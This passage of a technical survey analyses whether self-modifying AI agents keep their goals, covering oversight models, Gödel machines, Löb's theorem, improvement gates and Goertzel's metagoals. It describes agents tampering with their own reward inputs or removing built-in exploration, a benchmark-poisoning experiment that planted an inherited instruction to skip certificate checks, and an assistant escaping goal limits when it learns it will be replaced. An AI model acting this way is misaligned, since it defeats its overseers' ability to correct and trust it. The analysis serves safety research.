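Suppose k is the weight a subagent gives to speed over accuracy, and the target is 0.5. Two subagents with equal shares have goals of 0.3 and 0.7, so V = 0.04. If fast answers pay better and g = 0.5, the faster subagent's resources grow by 0.1 more than the average and the slower one's by 0.1 less. This pushes the average goal towards speed at a rate of Vg = 0.02. With γ = 0.2, the pull of control balances the push at a distance of

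$$\frac{Vg}{\gamma} = \frac{0.04 \times 0.5}{0.2} = 0.1$$

from the target, so the average settles at 0.6. This assumes that the push does not grow too quickly as the average moves. If Vg rose by 0.3 for every unit of distance, a pull of 0.2 per unit would be too weak and the average would run away from the target.

By this formula, doubling γ only halves the offset, while setting g to zero removes it. Qian concludes that designers should correct what the environment rewards before increasing oversight.

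### Whether the offset lasts

The calculation holds V at 0.04, but control pulls both subagents towards the same target and therefore towards each other. The distance between them shrinks by a factor of e^(−γt), and the variance shrinks at least as fast as the square of that. Solving the equations for the two subagents from the start gives a different result:

| Time | Goals | Share of the faster subagent | Variance | Distance of average from target |
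|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30, 0.70 | 50% | 0.040 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0.40, 0.60 | 62% | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.47, 0.53 | 70% | 0.0006 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.496, 0.504 | 73% | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

The offset stays below 0.025, a quarter of the predicted value, and then disappears. The faster subagent ends up with most of the resources, but by then it has almost the same goal as the slower one.

A lasting offset needs a source of new variation, such as random changes to the subagents' goals. Qian treats V as "quasi-static", meaning it changes slowly enough to be held fixed in the equation, and does not work out the full treatment. Qian also says that noise maintains the required variety, but the equation for individual goals has no noise term.

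Adding one changes the advice. Suppose random changes add variance at a constant rate s while control removes it at a rate of 2γV. The variance then settles at s/2γ, and the offset becomes

$$\frac{Vg}{\gamma} = \frac{sg}{2\gamma^2}.$$

A rate of s = 0.016 keeps V at 0.04 and the offset at 0.1, as in Qian's calculation. But doubling γ now cuts the offset to 0.025, not 0.05, because stronger control also reduces variety. Oversight therefore works better than Qian's formula implies, as long as it doesn't affect the noise, though only removing the reward for deviation eliminates the offset completely.

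Qian fixed the predictions in advance, then tested the offset on populations of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. In all 72 runs, the variety of goals stayed below the minimum that Qian had set for a valid test. The agents converged on particular goals, and changes in incentives or control had either no effect or a sudden, complete one. Small models had also failed to produce the conditions the formula needs. Qian "retired" the formula to a purely mathematical result, neither confirmed nor refuted.

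Near the point where the agents switched from one goal to another, reducing the reward for deviation brought every run to the target, while stronger control had no effect. This result supports Qian's advice, but Qian reports the test as exploratory rather than planned.

### The evidence from live models

Most of Qian's positive results concern how well agents perceive the world, not whether their goals drift. The theory measures value by how fast an agent's reinvested resources grow. Under this theory, a signal can increase the growth rate by at most its *mutual information* with the world, the amount by which it reduces uncertainty. For example, an agent that bets on fair coin tosses at even odds gains nothing on average. If it always knows the result in advance, it can double its money each round. That is a growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, which equals the information in the signal.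 Qian acknowledges that this generalises John Kelly's work from 1956.

To test it, Qian gave ten models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters three sets of classification questions. The mutual information between a model's answers and the correct ones rose almost in step with its accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.977). Growth on questions held back from the calibration rose by 0.935 for each unit of information, and by 0.953 after Qian added tasks in reasoning, step-by-step computation and coding.

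Qian calculated growth from the models' right and wrong answers, as if someone had bet on those answers. The models themselves did not reinvest anything. Qian points out that growth equals information by definition on the questions used for calibration. A slope close to 1 on the other questions therefore mainly shows that a model makes similar mistakes on both sets.

In a test on Claude Opus 4.8, agents with different signals bet against each other in a market. The differences in how fast their wealth grew matched the differences in their information to within 0.046. In one condition, two signals were worthless separately but together determined the answer, and the agents worked out how to combine them. In a live market, the agents' ranking by how well they did matched their ranking by information in four of five trials. One supporting check failed because identical agents did not end up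 with equal wealth.

The theory has also needed a major correction. The first four versions claimed that the sum of the growth rates of all the agents in a fleet could not exceed the total uncertainty about the world. An outside reviewer found the error. If two agents each know every coin toss in advance and bet separately, each grows at 0.69, for a total of 1.39, although each toss contains only 0.69 of uncertainty. The fifth version limits the claim to agents that pool their money and information, but its limitations section still repeats the original claim. The fifth version names no journal or conference, and Qian notes that nobody has independently replicated the results.

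Goals change over time in this theory, unlike in Lee and colleagues' model, but it is still incomplete as a model of self-modification. The members never choose those changes or anticipate their effects, and the target k* and the strength of control γ are set from outside. An agent that could rewrite itself might change either of them. If its average goal had drifted to 0.6, it might reset the target to 0.6, and the model's offset would then be zero.

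## Will a successor keep the goal? Proofs and their limits

An agent with write access to its own code can choose to change its goals, which Qian's members never do. The strictest safeguard is to let the agent rewrite itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed one of the early internal markets, described a design for such an agent.

### The Gödel machine

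Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied formulas that refer to themselves. The machine starts with two subroutines. One acts on the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the environment, the resources each computation uses and the utility function, which is typically the expected sum of future rewards.

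The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, and it looks for a proof of one kind of theorem:

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code}).$$

When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

The right-hand side includes whatever the present code would find later. Suppose the research assistant's code is worth 50 as it stands, and a rewrite worth 60 is available. If searching further would lose 3 but lead to a rewrite worth 70, keeping the present code is worth 67. The machine cannot prove that 60 is more than 67, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* generalises this. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The proof must also account for all the later rewrites that the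 first one leads to.

The machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the new function does better by the old one's standard. To replace its goal with "return 1", the assistant would have to prove that the change leads to more answered questions, which is normally false.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the machine also needs them to be true. Suppose one axiom falsely states that the user never opens notes more than a week old. The assistant could then prove that deleting old notes to save space raises its utility, and it would never derive a contradiction that exposed the error. A machine can also keep its goal and still disappoint its designer. Schmidhuber notes that if a task rewards repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, and only repeat that action.

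The search is also very slow at first. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs and gives longer programs exponentially smaller shares. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. A proof that this program could produce in a single step might take about 10²⁰ steps to find, which is more than 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. The machine may speed up its searcher, but it must first use the slow searcher to find a proof that justifies the change.

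Some good rewrites have no proof, because any consistent system of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. This does not worry Schmidhuber, since humans cannot do much about an improvement whose value nobody can prove. But engineers routinely adopt improvements because they pass tests. One important improvement that a proof-based agent has trouble justifying is a successor that reasons the way it does.

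### Why a parent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called this *tiling* because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem (1955) is an obstacle to the most direct way of building such an agent.

Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let □φ stand for the statement "T proves φ". *Löb's theorem* is

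$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T already proves φ. A person might expect a sound system to prove this conditional for every φ, but it cannot.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T with "φ is false" added as an axiom proves that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, because a contradiction derived from "φ is false" would give T a proof of φ. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. So "φ is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

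Suppose the research assistant's goal G is that none of the user's files is ever lost, and it takes an action a only if T proves a → G. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T.

1. The assistant knows the successor's rule but not which actions the successor will take. It wants a successor because the successor will find actions that it has not found itself.
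2. From the rule, it can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves b → G. In symbols, b → □(b → G).
3. To approve the successor, it has to prove b → G itself, for every b the successor might take.
4. It could get from step 2 to step 3 if it could prove □(b → G) → (b → G), which means that T is right about b.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves b → G.

General trust in T therefore doesn't help the assistant approve the successor. The assistant has to prove, without relying on that trust, that each action the successor might take is safe. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The assistant can still check any proof the successor shows it. It could build a successor that submits every proof for approval, but that successor could act only as fast as the assistant could check, and the assistant could never stop checking.

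The assistant also can't adopt the axiom "whatever I prove is true". The new system would then prove □φ → φ for every φ, including "0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. It could then prove that any rewrite is an improvement.

The obstacle affects the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they justify are good, and the machine cannot prove in general that its own axioms lead to good rewrites. It might still prove that the speedup is useful in special cases, for example if the saved time goes to the subroutine that acts on the world.

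### Trust that runs out

A stronger system can justify trust in a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ do the same for T₁. An agent that uses T₁ can complete step 4 for a successor that uses T₀, because the extra axioms let it conclude that whatever the successor proves is true.

An assistant that starts with T₃ can therefore approve a successor with T₂, which can approve one with T₁, which can approve one with T₀. The last agent can't approve any successor that reasons as it does. Starting at a higher level only delays this. An assistant that starts with T₁₀₀₀ and replaces itself every night reaches T₀ in less than three years. Logicians can extend the sequence beyond the finite levels, but every descending path through it is still finite. Each successor can also prove less than its parent could, which is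 strange for a self-improving agent.

An endless chain of versions, each fully trusting the next, would have a different problem, called the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose the goal is that somebody presses a button at some point, and each version can either press it or leave it to its successor. If a version can prove that its successor will ensure the button gets pressed, it may leave the job to the successor. Every later version can reason the same way, so the button is never pressed. A deadline removes the paradox, but not every goal has one.

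### What the remedies cost

Work on this problem is called *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author cannot write a character much cleverer than the author. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take a requirement from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that they call the Vingean Principle. The parent must be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict, by reasoning about the successor's general properties. People do this when they expect a chess program to beat them without knowing which moves it will play. The parent therefore needs some general ground for trusting the successor's reasoning, and a proof-based parent that uses the same proof system as its successor has no such ground.

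Another remedy replaces proof with probability. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he did not prove that any agent tiles. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and co-authors introduced *logical induction*, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are prices in a market where simple programs place bets, and the method sets them so that no such program can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A logical inductor learns to trust its later judgement, so if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of 90%, it gives the statement about 90% now.

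This trust comes only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long it takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to run on real problems. The trust also covers only the successor's beliefs, and a successor with accurate beliefs can still have a different goal. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* index of forum posts lists a 2018 attempt to build tiling agents from logical inductors, "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

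Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They start with a case in which ordinary agents of this kind want to change themselves. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a loss of $10, so an agent that reconsiders will refuse. If the agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would therefore keep its goal but change how it makes decisions, so that it pays on heads.

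*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed, removes the motive for this rewrite. The agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, it uses a single calculation to choose a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. The two are worth the same if rewards depend only on outward behaviour, an assumption the proof calls *fairness*. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could punish agents that don't modify themselves.

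The proof is easy because the agent makes every decision at once, leaving no later decision for it to trust. The result therefore does not satisfy the Vingean Principle. In another version, the agent chooses one action at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a green or a red button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that it chose red the other time, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2, so it presses red and misses the $10.

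To prove tiling for this version, Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent never faces such traps. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. They also try narrower assumptions, such as limiting each self-modification to a single response. They describe all their results as sketches.

### Three agents and one offer

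Everitt and colleagues, who described the chess agent with the faulty interface, leave aside how an agent could prove anything about its successor. They assume an agent that can calculate expected utilities exactly, and ask what it would choose. Their agents assign an action the value

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u(h_k)\right],$$

where t is the present moment, hₖ is everything that has happened by moment k, u scores each moment from 0 to 1, and γ is a discount factor below 1. If the agent can rewrite itself, this formula is ambiguous in two ways. The function u could be the agent's present utility function or the one it will have later. The future actions could come from its present policy or from its successor's.

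Everitt and colleagues define three agents that resolve the ambiguity differently. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but predicts that it will keep acting as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and predicts what its successor will actually do.

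Suppose each agent can either keep its goal or rewrite it. Keeping the goal scores 10 by the agent's present values. Rewriting it scores 0 by those values and 100 by the new ones.

| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keep |

The ignorant agent gives rewriting its goal a value of 10 because it calculates as if it would still pursue the old goal afterwards, so it is indifferent to the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues expect this flaw in agents whose designers assumed that an agent's actions cannot affect the agent itself.

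Their main theorem concerns the realistic agent. If its first policy π₁ is optimal, then every later policy πₜ satisfies

$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

for every history h that the agent actually brings about, where Q₁ is the realistic value by the original utility function. Every successor's action is therefore as good, by the original goal, as the action the original agent would have taken.

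The proof is by induction. Suppose the current version acts optimally by the original goal and is considering a successor that would act worse after some possible input. Because the agent gives every input a probability above zero, this flaw lowers the successor's expected value. The agent could take the same outward action and install the original policy, which lacks the flaw, so it rejects the flawed successor. The next version is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies to each version after it.

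The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run the same decisions on faster code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by Bill Hibbard, also concluded that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function. But Hibbard's agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, so it stays the same when options tie. Everitt and colleagues point out that with this rule even the ignorant agent would not modify itself. Their theorem improves on Hibbard's because it holds however the agent breaks ties.

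Some of the model's assumptions are demanding. The agent must know which of its actions modify it, and nobody else can modify it. The environment can respond only to the agent's outward actions, not to changes inside it. This last assumption is close to Demski and colleagues' fairness assumption, and the predictor with the coin violates it because the predictor's payment depends on what the agent would have done.

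The theorem also protects only the utility function, not its inputs. A realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program to report a win after every game. Some changes are unwelcome even though they serve the agent's present goal. An agent has to explore to find out whether its model of the world is wrong, but exploring usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to remove any exploration its designers built in.

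### Agents that are only nearly rational

The theorem also requires the first policy to be exactly optimal, and no real agent's policy is. In 2020, Jakub Tětek and co-authors examined four ways in which a self-modifying agent can fall short of perfect rationality:

- it does not always choose the best action;
- its utility function differs somewhat from what people want;
- its model of the environment is inaccurate;
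- it discounts the future at the wrong rate.

They found that the harm from the last three flaws does not grow over time. An agent with one of these flaws is perfectly rational by its own mistaken standards, so it builds successors that make the same mistake but add no new ones. With the first flaw, the harm can grow exponentially.

Discounting explains why. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a perfect score of 1 at every moment has a total value of 10, and suppose the agent accepts any action within 0.1 of the best. If it can't modify itself, it reconsiders at every moment, so its total shortfall is at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. If it can modify itself, it evaluates the successor's whole future now. A loss that begins n moments from now counts for only 0.9ⁿ of its size, so the agent will accept a later loss of up to 0.1/0.9ⁿ.

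| Moments before the successor goes wrong | Largest loss the agent will accept from then on (maximum 10) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 22 | 1.0 |
| 44 | 10 |

The agent may therefore install a successor that works perfectly for 44 moments and achieves nothing after that, because the loss is less than 0.1 by its present calculation. The same tolerance allows flaws triggered by rare inputs. If an input has a probability of one in a thousand, even a total failure after it produces an expected loss of at most 0.01. The proof for the perfectly rational agent relied on rejecting successors with this kind of flaw.

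The first flaw is also the hardest to avoid, since any agent that approximates the value of its actions, or stops thinking to save time, will sometimes choose a slightly worse action. The third flaw can be more serious than it looks. If the agent's inaccurate model includes mistakes about which actions modify the agent, the theorem of Everitt and colleagues no longer applies, and the agent may behave like the ignorant agent.

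### No perfect test for improvements

An agent that can't prove its successor is good might test it instead. In many current systems, a language model proposes a change to its own code or prompt, and an automated *gate*, such as a test suite or a second model, accepts or rejects it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls a gate *sound* if it accepts only real improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them. The paper proves that no program that always gives an answer can be both.

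The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The present agent scores 0. For any gate, there is a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Accepting the candidate is a mistake because it then scores 0, which is no improvement on the present agent. Rejecting it is also a mistake, because it then scores 1. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

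The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that it is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what programs do. They add that the problem remains even if the gate has the easier job of picking one improvement from a list and can read the code that generates the list. The list can contain one candidate that works only if the gate does not pick it, while the others are no better than the present agent.

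Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could try every sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program of this kind.

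The result still allows gates that are only sound. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and the Gödel machine is a more useful example, at least when its axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show that a sound gate based on proofs must miss infinitely many real improvements under their simple score. A computer could list every pair of programs for which the gate accepts a proof, but it couldn't list every real improvement, because that would mean recognising every program that never outputs 1, including those that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the first list would produce a complete list of real improvements, which is impossible.

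A cautious designer may accept missing some improvements. Rejecting a candidate that works only when rejected loses little, and the theorem doesn't measure the value of the other missed improvements. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a gate that works well on the changes an agent is likely to propose.

A gate can also be both sound and complete if it scores a fixed number of candidates by running each for at most T steps. It can then check them all and find any improvement measurable within that limit. The self-referring candidate fails here because it would have to run the gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

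But the guarantee covers only what happens within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
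| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow solution and breaks another. None of the programs tries to deceive the gate or refers to itself. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with one.

A real system has passed a related flaw on to later versions of itself. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can modify both a second agent that performs tasks and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters poisoned the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The first agent then added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks,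 even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. Pu and colleagues also warn that earlier safety checks may no longer be valid when a system revises its own improvement procedure, so somebody has to repeat them.

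## Metagoals: goal stability as a fixed point

A designer who can neither prove nor fully test that a successor keeps its goal might settle for making this likely. Goertzel (2014) tried this in *GOLEM* with a *meta-architecture*, an outer structure that can wrap around many different AI systems. The system inside may improve radically, and a narrow AI program supplies it with probability estimates. Goertzel argued informally that such a system might preserve its initial goals.

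For the research assistant, the outer structure might hold the goal of answering the user's questions and the test that any rewrite has to pass, while everything inside it can change. The goal is then only as safe as the structure around it. A designer can make keeping the structure part of the agent's goal, but any resulting guarantee covers only agents with goals of that kind. Goertzel's December 2024 proposal is meant to work without a permanently fixed part.

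### A goal about changing goals

The agent spends most of its time on its ordinary goals and some of it on a metagoal, which limits how those goals may change. Let G(t) be its ordinary goals at time t, and let d be a *metric*, a rule that gives the distance between two sets of goals. The basic metagoal is

$$d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c \cdot d(G(t), G(t-N)), \quad c < 1.$$

In each interval of N steps, the goals must change by less than c times as much as they did in the previous interval. Suppose the goal is a single number, the weight the assistant gives to the user's questions, c is 0.6 and N is a week. If the weight changed by 0.1 last week, it must change by less than 0.06 this week and less than 0.036 next week. An agent whose goals have stopped changing breaks the rule as written, because 0 is not less than 0.6 × 0. Replacing "less than" with "at most" fixes this, but then the goals can never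 change again after one week without change.

Goertzel models the agent as a probability distribution R(t) over its states, including its goals and memory, during a longer interval of M steps. An operator F turns each distribution into the next, so that R(t + M) = F(R(t)). He argues that the metagoal makes F a contraction on average. By the contraction mapping theorem, the agent would then converge to a unique distribution that F leaves unchanged. From then on, its behaviour and self-modification would be statistically the same from one long interval to the next.

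### Small changes that add up

Suppose the weight on the user's questions starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1, and so on. Each change is half the one before, so the assistant satisfies the metagoal every week. But the changes add up to 0.8, so the weight settles at 0.1. The assistant ends with a stable goal that is far from the one it started with.

If the first change is a, the total can come arbitrarily close to a/(1 − c). With a first change of 0.05, this limit is 0.1 when c is 0.5, but 0.5 when c is 0.9. The metagoal puts no limit on the first change. A designer could add one, or require the goals to stay within a fixed distance of the original. The second rule would stop the drift at that distance, but the agent would need a permanent record of its original goals, and it would have to leave both the record and the rule unchanged.

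### Where the contraction comes from

The metagoal concerns two successive changes in one agent, whereas a contraction reduces the difference between two agents that start in different states. Goertzel states that the metagoal shrinks the difference between two systems with different goals, but he does not derive this from its effect on a single agent.

A contraction makes successive goal changes shrink, but changes can also shrink without one. Suppose one assistant starts with a weight of 0.2 and another with 0.7, and both raise it by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, and so on. Both obey the metagoal, but their weights settle at 0.4 and 0.9, as far apart as they began, whereas a contraction would bring them closer together.

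Contraction of the distribution does not guarantee a stable goal either. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin every Monday to choose between answering questions and tidying notes as its goal. The distribution is half and half after every toss, whatever the goal was before. This is a contraction with a factor of 0, yet the assistant changes its goal about every other week. The metagoal would rule out the coin tosses, but then it would keep the goal stable without the theorem.

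A true contraction would defeat the designer's purpose, because the agent would converge to the same distribution over goals from any starting point. An assistant that began with the goal of helping the user would end up with the same probabilities for each goal as one that began with the goal of misleading the user. That is acceptable only if the fixed distribution happens to favour the right goals.

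The fixed distribution also covers memory and abilities, so average ability no longer rises at the fixed point, though individual agents can still change unpredictably, as Goertzel notes. This fits badly with his aim of open-ended self-improvement. Applying the theorem to the goals alone would avoid the problem, but how an agent changes its goals depends on what it has learned, so the goals alone do not follow one fixed rule.

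Goertzel calls the argument heuristic and lists seven ways it could fail. For example, the agent may put too little effort into the metagoal, rare events may cause large jumps, or the metric may miss an important kind of change. He also mentions, as a complication, that the agent might have several stable sets of goals, but there was nothing unusual about the assistants that settled at 0.4 and 0.9.

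### What random disturbances leave behind

Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep the changes from ever reaching zero. The goals would settle into a small "tremor", like a damped oscillator that receives random kicks. But an oscillator has a spring that pulls it back to one place, as well as friction that slows it down. The metagoal only slows changes to the goals, as friction would, and doesn't pull them back to any particular state.

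Suppose each week's change is half of last week's change plus a random nudge of about 0.01. The weekly changes settle at a typical size of about 0.012, but the weight's typical distance from its starting value keeps growing because the changes add up. It reaches about 0.2 after 100 weeks and 0.4 after 400. If the agent instead removed half of the weight's distance from its original value every week, the same nudges would keep that distance at typically about 0.012, however long the agent ran. This correction again requires a record of the original goal.

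### Changing the metagoal and the metric

So far, the agent can change its goals but not the metagoal or the metric. Goertzel next allows the metagoal to change too, provided its changes also shrink by the factor c. He argues that this strengthens the case for convergence, because the metagoal becomes stable along with the goals.

But changes to the metagoal add up as well. Suppose the metagoal sets its own share of the agent's effort, starting at 20%. The agent cuts the share by 10 percentage points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. The share approaches zero even though the agent follows the rule throughout.

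In the most flexible version, the metric can change too, since a smarter agent may find better ways to compare goals. At each moment the agent uses its current metric to measure changes in its goals, the metagoal and the metric itself. The agent can cheat by changing which differences matter, but not by halving all distances, because the same metric measures both the last change and the next one.

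Suppose the assistant's goals are accuracy and confidentiality, and the size of a change is the change in accuracy plus w times the change in confidentiality. The number w starts at 1 and halves every week, so its own changes shrink as required. With c = 0.8, the agent could do this:

| w | Last change in accuracy | Next change in accuracy | Change in confidentiality, both weeks | Measured size, last to next | Ratio |
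|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.1 | 0.300 to 0.220 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.1 | 0.170 to 0.122 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.1 | 0.097 to 0.068 | 0.70 |
| 0.125 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.1 | 0.056 to 0.038 | 0.69 |

Every ratio stays below 0.8 however long the pattern continues, but the weight on confidentiality moves by 0.1 every week. If it starts at 1 and falls, it reaches zero after ten weeks. With w fixed at 1, the agent would have broken the rule by the third comparison.

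Goertzel handles the changing metric by introducing a fixed "super-metric" that compares whole combinations of goals, metagoal and metric. The super-metric is a tool for the analysis, and the agent never uses it. He assumes that changes that shrink when measured by the agent's own metric also shrink when measured by the super-metric. This assumption fails in the example. A fixed minimum for w would repair this, because the shrinking changes to the metric would then matter less and less, but the minimum would be another thing the agent must not change.

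### Limiting the pace

Goertzel first adapts the contraction approach to moderated goal evolution, in which goals may keep changing slowly. The agent estimates the most its goals could plausibly have changed over an interval, and the gap between this estimate and a target must shrink by the factor c each time. Suppose the target is 0.05 and c is 0.5. An estimate of 0.13 is 0.08 too high, so the next one must be below 0.09. But an estimate of 0.01 is 0.04 too low, so a very steady agent would have to make its goals less steady. A designer who wants only an upper limit should count only the amount by which the estimate exceeds the target. Goertzel suggests that the agent might obtain its estimate by proving a bound on its own future changes, which could run into the Löbian obstacle.

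He considers these metagoals "blunt instruments", because they demand steady improvement at every step. For agents with abundant computing power he proposes another kind, based on Schauder's theorem. By this theorem, a continuous rule that maps a non-empty, compact, convex set of states into itself has at least one fixed point. *Compact* means roughly that, for any chosen distance, a finite number of sample states can come within that distance of all the others. *Convex* means that any weighted average of two states in the set is also in the set. The new metagoal gives the agent three instructions:

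- change the goals by at most k in each interval;
- keep future states, with high probability, in a compact and convex set, and make them depend continuously on earlier ones;
- choose self-modifications through an intelligent search, for example by simulating modified versions of itself.

If the metagoal and the metric can change too, each has its own limit per interval.

The theorem's conditions are now instructions to the agent, but nobody has shown that an agent could follow them. Compactness rules out unlimited growth. Goertzel defends it for periods when hardware and energy are limited, but an agent that can buy more processors may leave the compact set. Continuity rules out abrupt switches, such as when a near tie led one copy of CompanionAgent to speak and another to stay silent. Goertzel replies that the probabilities of the agent's actions can vary smoothly even when single decisions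 change abruptly. This is true if the agent chooses somewhat randomly, with probabilities that depend smoothly on the scores. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action still switches abruptly, unless something else blurs the scores.

Even when the conditions hold, the theorem only establishes that a fixed point exists. The daily share that alternated between 0.2 and 0.8 meets all the conditions and has a fixed point at 0.5, but it never reaches it. Goertzel relies on the search to find the fixed point. Constructive versions of the theorem include a procedure that divides the space into blocks, tests points in each and subdivides the promising ones until it finds a state that the rule barely changes. Machine learning could predict which blocks to test.

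An agent that simulated itself well enough might find such a state, but it could be far from the agent's present goals. With k = 0.01, the goals could move by 0.5 in 50 intervals. The limit would still help someone monitoring the agent, who would have most of those 50 intervals to notice the change and intervene.

### Self-understanding and the hybrid metagoal

The search works only if the agent can predict what modified versions of itself will do. Goertzel concludes that an agent with the Schauder-based metagoal will tend to keep itself simple enough to analyse, and that an agent with a contraction metagoal will have a weaker tendency to do so.

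This gives the agent a reason to understand itself but doesn't make it able to. If it has already become too complicated to predict, it may be unable to tell which change would simplify it. The metagoal also competes with the agent's ordinary goals. A new search routine might double the assistant's accuracy while making its behaviour harder to predict, and whether the agent adopted it would depend on how much weight the metagoal has. An agent that understood itself would not necessarily be understandable to people.

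In practice Goertzel favours a *hybrid metagoal*. The agent lets its goals, metagoal and metric evolve at a moderate pace when circumstances allow, and otherwise falls back on simpler options such as keeping its goals stable. If it has been failing badly at its ordinary goals, it leans towards letting them change, even when the formal conditions do not hold. If neither approach seems compatible with its survival or growth, it may modify itself more adventurously.

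These exceptions remove the protection when a designer may need it most. An assistant that learns its user plans to replace it could conclude that survival is infeasible under both metagoals, which would free it to change any goal. The exception for failing goals has a milder version of the same problem. An agent that wants to satisfy its goals and may change them can succeed by adopting easier ones, as the chess agent did in one step.

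In Goertzel's defence, a rigid goal can also be dangerous if the world changes or the designers chose it badly. He does not offer the hybrid as a guarantee. He describes the proofs as rough sketches and says the underlying problem is "not going to be fully solvable in any general and realistic way". He aims to bias how an agent develops, and he calls for experiments as well as better mathematics.

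### The case against immutable parts

Nearly every repair so far has kept something fixed, such as a record of the original goals or a minimum weight in the metric. Goertzel doubts that this can work for human-level AI. He also rejects building guardrails into the motivational system and having AI systems guard one another.

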